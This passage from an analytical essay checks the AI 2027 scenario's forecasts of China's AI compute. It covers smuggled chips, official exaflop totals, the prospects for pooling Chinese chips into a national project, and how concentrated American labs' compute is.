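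237,000 ÷ 55% ≈ 431,000, to allow for idle time on inference chips

431,000 + 128,000 for training ≈ 558,000

558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million, to cover the whole fleet

The last step assumes that 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment. If the share were 10 percent, the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle inference chips, and training chips that work for only four months of the year. ChinaTalk's 20 percent is the share of the fleet "doing anything at a given moment", so it should apply only to the chips that are working. Averaged over a year, training uses about 34,000 H100e:

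(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million

That is half the published figure. ChinaTalk's analysts reached their numbers separately and took the agreement as a sign that they were roughly right. But the demand estimate can easily change by a factor of two in either direction, so the agreement adds very little support to the chip count.

### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes totals for the country's AI computing power in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, or about the output of 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Tao reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured at 16 bits. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. In April 2026 the reported total was 1,882, and the target for 2030 is 9,800.

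| Date | Official total (exaflops) | H100s, if every figure used 16-bit ratings |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| Reported in April 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| 2030, target | 9,800 | 9.8 million |

The conversion for the end of 2025 is close to other estimates of China's compute, but this may be a coincidence. The H100 counts would halve if some of the later totals used 8-bit ratings. Official totals can also include old or weak processors that Epoch AI leaves out, and there is no public list of chips or data centres to check the totals against. A company with smuggled chips might not report them.

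The totals also seem to grow too fast. Between June and December 2025 they rose by about 800 exaflops, or 800,000 H100e at 16 bits. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China acquired about 1.1 million H100e in all of 2025, including smuggled chips. Tao notes that the research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. The government probably changed what it counts or the unit it uses.

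Dividing an official total by Epoch AI's world stock therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of China's share. The 2030 target still indicates the government's ambitions, whatever the unit, as long as the unit doesn't change again. Going from 1,882 to 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 1.4-fold a year, while the world's stock has recently been growing more than 2.5-fold a year. Targets are usually minimums, but if China only met this one, its share would fall unless growth elsewhere slowed sharply.

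### Adding the smuggled chips

Epoch AI's data on sales and smuggling can be combined into a single estimate of the compute in China. The shares below are calculated from that data, but Epoch AI isn't responsible for them.

The world total of roughly 20 million H100e, for chips sold by the end of 2025, comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Just over 5 percent of that is slightly more than 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies 1.1 to 1.2 million, and the table uses 1.1 million.

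Smuggled chips raise China's total but leave the world total unchanged. Nvidia sold them to somebody, so they are already among the 20 million, under another owner. The calculation is therefore:

China's share = (recorded chips + smuggled chips) ÷ world stock

| Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | Smuggled (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | China's share | Smuggled part of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
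| None | 0 | 1.1 million | 5.5% | 0% |
| Low | 290,000 | 1.4 million | 7% | 21% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.8 million | 9% | 38% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.7 million | 13.5% | 59% |

Epoch AI describes its median estimate of smuggled compute as roughly a third of China's total, while the table gives 38 percent. The difference could come from loose rounding or from the table's omission of smaller Chinese chip designers. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of 200,000 H100e for those designers brings China's total to just under 2 million H100e and lowers the smuggled share to 34 percent.

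Including those designers puts China's share at just under 10 percent, which agrees with the customs-based estimate. The range becomes 8 to 14 percent, nearly all of it due to uncertainty about smuggling. Changing the recorded total by 100,000 H100e in either direction moves China's share by only half a percentage point.

These are shares of chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. China's share of chips in operation was probably a little higher than its share of sales, because American companies had bought most of the newest chips.

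Epoch AI estimates that Meta alone owned 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is more than the central estimate for all the chips in China, including smuggled ones.

### Testing the 12 percent

Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, which was a good forecast, somewhat below the number of chips sold and above the number in operation. China's 12 percent share of that would be 2.2 million, compared with a central estimate of 1.8 to 2 million. *AI 2027* was therefore 10 to 20 percent too high on China's compute and about 10 percent too low on the world's.

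The scenario's own date for the 12 percent is mid-2026, when it gives China 3 million H100e. Estimates from several sources can be added up for that date:

| Part of China's compute in mid-2026 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Made in China or legally imported by the end of 2025 | 1.3 million |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 0.66 million |
| Chinese-designed chips from the first half of 2026 | 0.45 million |
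| Legal Nvidia imports in the first half of 2026 | 0.1 million |
| Smuggled in the first half of 2026, at the 2025 rate | 0.24 million |
| All | 2.75 million |

The 0.45 million is the sum of about 90,000 H100e from smaller designers and the middle of the range for the 572,000 accelerators that Huawei shipped. The total is within a tenth of the scenario's 3 million, which is close for a forecast published in April 2025 about a partly secret trade. Luck played some part, since the scenario's errors on smuggling and legal imports partly cancelled out.

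The share was further off because the world total grew faster than Dean expected. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e. At that growth rate, the next two quarters would add 5 million and 6.3 million, bringing the world's stock to about 31 million in mid-2026, compared with the 27 million that Dean's projections imply.

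China's share in mid-2026 was therefore about 9 percent. Even if China had the scenario's 3 million, its share would have been just under 10 percent. The ends of Epoch AI's smuggling range give shares of 7 and 13 percent, so 12 percent is still possible, but only if smuggling was well above Epoch AI's median estimate.

SemiAnalysis's claim that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips had reached China doesn't raise the estimate that far. The 1.5 gigawatts most likely corresponds to about 1.4 million H100e by November 2026. The world's stock was probably around 44 million by then, so smuggled chips would have been about 3 percent of it, the same share as in Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025. If the 1.5 gigawatts covered only the chips' own power, the smuggled share would be about twice as large and China's total share would be close to 12 percent.

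The other figures from the authors of *AI 2027* use different definitions, so they need different tests:

| What the share measures | The authors' figure | Evidence for about the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ownership | 8 to 9%, for the four largest Chinese technology companies | 5.5%, for all Chinese companies |
| Chips in China | 12% in *AI 2027*, 15% in *Why America Wins* | 9 to 10% |
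| Chips that Chinese companies use | 13 to 14% | 14 to 15% |

Dean's estimate of China's compute use has held up best. Adding the 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rented abroad to the nearly 2 million in China gives almost 3 million, or 14 to 15 percent of the world's stock. He attributed too much compute to the Big Four and too little to smuggling and rentals, but these errors mostly offset each other in his total for use. The 15 percent estimate in *Why America Wins* looks too high for chips in China.

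### Flat, falling or rising

China's share of the world's AI compute rises only if its share of new compute is larger than its share of existing compute. *AI 2027* assumes the two shares stay about equal, with the United States enforcing its export controls poorly and Chinese factories making enough weaker chips to keep pace.

This was nearly true in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, so the stock must have been about 6.7 million H100e at the start of the year. Subtracting the year's Huawei chips and H20s from China's recorded total leaves about 480,000 H100e at the end of 2024.

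| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 6.7 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
| China's share, recorded chips only | 7% | 5.5% |
| China's share, with Epoch AI's median for smuggling | 10% | 9% |

Epoch AI's ownership data show a clear fall in China's share because they leave out smuggled chips. Smuggling tripled in 2025 and offset most of the loss, so the recorded share could fall while the total share stayed nearly flat. The recorded share fell mainly because American companies were spending much more, while Washington and then Beijing stopped the H20 trade.

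China's total share probably fell faster in 2026. If quarterly sales kept growing at You's rate, the world would add about 29 million H100e that year. China would add roughly 1.5 to 2.3 million, or 5 to 8 percent of the new compute, if smuggling continued at the 2025 rate. That would leave China with 7 to 9 percent of the stock. Customs data are consistent with this, since 何 reports that the United States got 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent since 2022.

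China's share would fall faster if Huawei's output stayed below 4 percent of Nvidia's and the United States stopped most smuggling. If investors lost patience and American companies cut their orders, the share could stop falling even without any improvement in Chinese chips.

*Europe 2031* forecasts that China's share will rise from 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031, but the 11 percent omits smuggled chips, which could account for most of this rise. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 450,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. Based on the power ratings of the likely models, those chips and the rest of the data centre need about 0.9 gigawatts. Adding them gives China between 14 and 15 percent of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025, nearly the share *Europe 2031* forecasts for 2031.

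A real rise in China's share of H100e would require more than reversing the trend of 2026, when Huawei's output grew about 1.6-fold while world sales grew 2.5-fold. The most plausible cause of such a change is the shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the AI Futures Project expects later in the decade. Even then, China's share would rise only if Chinese factories could get enough high-bandwidth memory to keep increasing their output.

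## How much of China's compute one project could gather

In *AI 2027*, a single Chinese project has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. As of December 2026, China had no public project of that kind, and its chips were split among rival companies and state-backed data centres. If the government had gathered two thirds of the chips in China at the end of 2025, the project would have had roughly three quarters as much compute as OpenAI. A year later it would probably have had less than half as much as OpenAI, because OpenAI's compute is growing faster.

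### How pooling narrows the gap

The AI Futures Project's fivefold gap between American and Chinese compute shrinks when one compares single projects, because many companies share the American total. If China has 15 percent of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into one project, that project has 10 percent. A leading American company with 15 to 20 percent would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much. The gap would be far wider if China did not pool its compute, since the group estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's total.

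The result depends heavily on China's national share:

American leader's advantage = leader's share ÷ (China's share × part that China pools)

The table keeps the pooled part at two thirds and the American total at 75 percent.

| China's share | Gap between countries | Chinese project's share | American leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 times | 10% | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 9% | 8 times | 6% | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
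| 5% | 15 times | 3.3% | 4.5 to 6 times |

The 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips, which a government could presumably also take over, so 9 percent is the better figure. With 9 percent, China would have to pool more than four fifths of its compute to have at least half as much as an American leader with 15 percent. If the leader had 20 percent, even pooling everything wouldn't be enough.

The AI Futures Project presents pooling as an assumption that favours China. It assumes China will centralise "almost all" of its compute, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027, while American companies barely combine theirs. The two-thirds figure is well short of "almost all", and the post doesn't explain the difference.

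### Who has China's chips

Nobody has published a full breakdown of China's compute by company. Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers in one category, and its estimates of compute use cover only American developers. The public evidence consists of spending reports and information about a few individual sites.

ByteDance probably has the most compute of any Chinese company. It spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That is more than twice what IFP estimates Nvidia earned that year from the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, so much of the money probably went on chips for data centres abroad. A Chinese national project would struggle to take over those chips.

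The other large companies are building separately too. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that one Alibaba site in Hebei province has H20 chips equivalent to 32,000 H100s. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips to Fuel Computing Power* reports that Baidu is setting up clusters of tens of thousands of chips and that Tencent is building its own clusters in several places.

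Huawei sells chips to these companies and also keeps some. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 3 percent of the compute in China in mid-2026, and 7 percent of what Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in the world. In *AI 2027*, the CDZ has 40 percent of China's compute by February 2027, a far larger share than any known Chinese site has.

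Chinese companies are still competing for new chips. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about orders after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). A month earlier, Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026) had reported that Huawei struggled to sell the Ascend 910C to large private companies, despite a government campaign for domestic chips. Beijing has shown that it can stop companies from buying Nvidia chips, but making them hand over the chips they already use would be a much bigger step.

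### The national data-centre plan

Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that Chinese officials were drafting a five-year plan for a national computing network, worth about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion). State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and connect them by 2028. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. The discussions were at an early stage.

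Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected this amount, 2 trillion yuan of investment, in January 2025. That is about $60 billion a year, while the large American cloud companies were due to spend $760 billion in 2026.

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Horinger site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e. At that price, $295 billion would buy roughly 3.7 million H100e, about as many as China is likely to have in total at the end of 2026. Better chips should lower the price over five years, but some of the money would go to communications networks.

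This network isn't a national AI project of the kind in *AI 2027*. The budget leaves out private companies' spending, and Bloomberg found it unclear how the network would work alongside their data centres. The network's stated uses include healthcare, transport and city management. An analyst at the research firm Forrester expects it to give more businesses access to powerful computers, which would spread compute among many users instead of concentrating it in one project.

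The network could still make pooling easier later. The government could redirect data centres run by state telecom companies more easily than ByteDance's, and the 80 percent quota would reduce the mix of foreign and domestic chips. But the 2028 target for connecting the sites is too late for the scenario, in which pooling is nearly complete in 2027.

ByteDance may build a large project faster than the state does. Aesop Academy (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the company was considering up to $70 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than the national plan's yearly average. The figure is second-hand and an upper limit, and ByteDance can't freely buy the best chips. If the figure is roughly right, the largest Chinese project could come from one company's ordinary spending, without government pooling.

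### DeepSeek's cluster in Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that most resembles the scenario's DeepCent, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At 0.51 H100e each, the chips would total 82,000 H100e. That is about as much as Horinger has now and less than 5 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

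The site could grow. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a project of roughly one gigawatt that might partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next Ascend 950 building to provide 37,000 H100e with 135 megawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt of chip capacity would provide about 270,000 H100e.

Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, takes the plan as confirmation that China's build-out has moved from planning to execution. That goes too far, because the installation depends on how many chips Huawei can make. TechNode reports that DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. In *AI 2027*, the government sends most of the country's new chips to DeepCent's site, whereas DeepSeek is one of several companies waiting for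 chips from Huawei.

### The difficulty of combining the chips

Even if the government ordered every company to hand over its chips, they wouldn't form one large computer. ChinaTalk's count for about the end of 2025 shows how mixed they are:

| Chips in China | H100e | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 701,000 | 39% |
| Smuggled chips, mostly Nvidia | 452,000 | 25% |
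| Legally imported Nvidia chips | 441,000 | 24% |
| Chips from nine other Chinese designers | 204,000 | 11% |
| AMD | 22,000 | 1% |

Roughly half of this stock is Nvidia chips, which run on CUDA software, and half is Huawei chips, which run on a separate system called CANN. A program written for one system needs work before it runs well on the other. Developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Many Chinese teams have therefore kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's Ascend chips for inference. A national project could do the same, but then only about half of its compute would be available for the largest training runs.

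Combining chips of different speeds can also waste compute. In a typical large training run, each chip processes part of the data, then the chips combine their results before the next step. If an H100 and an H20 get equal parts, the H100 spends most of its time waiting for the H20. Engineers can give the slower chip less work, but balancing many kinds of chips this way is difficult.

**Links between sites** are much slower than links inside a data centre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network across 40 cities that supposedly achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor, and the claim would be surprising for a large training run, whose efficiency would depend heavily on how often the sites exchanged results.

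A project doesn't need to use all its chips for one training run. Dean expects the leading company in 2027 to use only about 20 percent of its compute for training runs, with most of the rest going to running experiments, generating synthetic training data and serving customers. Different sites could do much of that work separately. Slow links between sites would therefore limit the size of China's largest training run more than the total amount of research it could do.

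Distance is probably a weak objection to using foreign data centres as well. A training run that stays inside one Malaysian data centre doesn't have to exchange results with China at every step, and Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk argues that communication delays probably prevent Chinese developers from using rented foreign chips for large-scale training, but a reader replied that rules on sending data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

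**Failures** become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip breaks down once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 has a breakdown about every 26 minutes, and the training run may have to go back to its last saved state. Matching 1 million H100s takes about 2 million Ascend 950DTs but only 440,000 of Nvidia's B200s, so the Chinese cluster would have failures more than four times as often even if each chip were equally reliable. The Ascend chips are probably less reliable, since Blablová and Rahman report high defect rates and frequent software crashes. Huawei's published training runs used only several thousand chips. A project that used smuggled Nvidia chips couldn't get Nvidia to service them.

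Existing customers would also lose capacity. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot had 100 million daily users during the Chinese New Year holiday in February, according to Fortune (2026). ChinaTalk's demand estimate implies that China's AI services need about 430,000 H100e, including idle time, or a quarter of the country's chips. That would leave enough for the project to pool two thirds of them. If the true need is twice as high, which is well within the estimate's uncertainty, the government would have to cut services to reach two thirds.

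A national project is possible despite these obstacles. Together, though, they mean that a project with 6 percent of the world's H100e would probably get less from that compute than an American company with the same amount, especially in its first year.

### How concentrated American compute is

The scenario's forecast for the leading American company has been more accurate than its forecast of Chinese pooling. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 9 percent of the compute from all chips sold by then, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 10 to 15 percent of the compute from chips in operation. Epoch AI's median estimates put Google DeepMind close behind OpenAI, at 1.58 million H100e, and Anthropic at 1.19 million.

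So no American developer had clearly reached 15 percent by the end of 2025, but Dean didn't expect one to. He uses OpenAI as his example of a leader, and has its share rising from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent at the end of 2027. The table compares steady growth between those two figures with Epoch AI's estimates and a rough projection based on those estimates.

| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100e) | World chips sold (H100e) | OpenAI's share | Dean's path |
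|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 390,000 | 6.7 million | 6% | 5% |
| 2025 | 1.74 million | 20 million | 9% | 8% |
| 2026, projected | 7 million | 49 million | 14% | 13% |
| 2027, projected | 20 million | 120 million | 16% | 20% |

The 2026 figure assumes that OpenAI's compute grows fourfold again, as Epoch AI thinks likely. The 2027 figure assumes that the company reaches 12 gigawatts, in line with its internal forecast of low double digits, and that its chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate. Both figures assume that world sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If world sales grew more slowly while OpenAI kept to its plans, its share would be higher.

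On these numbers, OpenAI is just below the scenario's range at the end of 2026 and enters it in 2027. Anthropic may have a similar amount of compute, since outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e, from its rival xAI. Ordinary contracts like this one are making American compute more concentrated.

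If China had 7 to 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, it would have 3.4 to 4.4 million H100e. A Chinese national project, which doesn't exist yet, would have 2.3 to 2.9 million if it gathered two thirds of that. OpenAI would have 2.4 to 3 times as much as the project.

Google could concentrate its compute without any government involvement. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's compute, but Epoch AI now estimates that it owns around a quarter. About half of that goes to Google's cloud business, and DeepMind probably uses less than half. If Google gave DeepMind all of it, DeepMind would have more than the 20 percent at the top of the scenario's range, and more than twice the compute of all the chips in China at the end of 2025.
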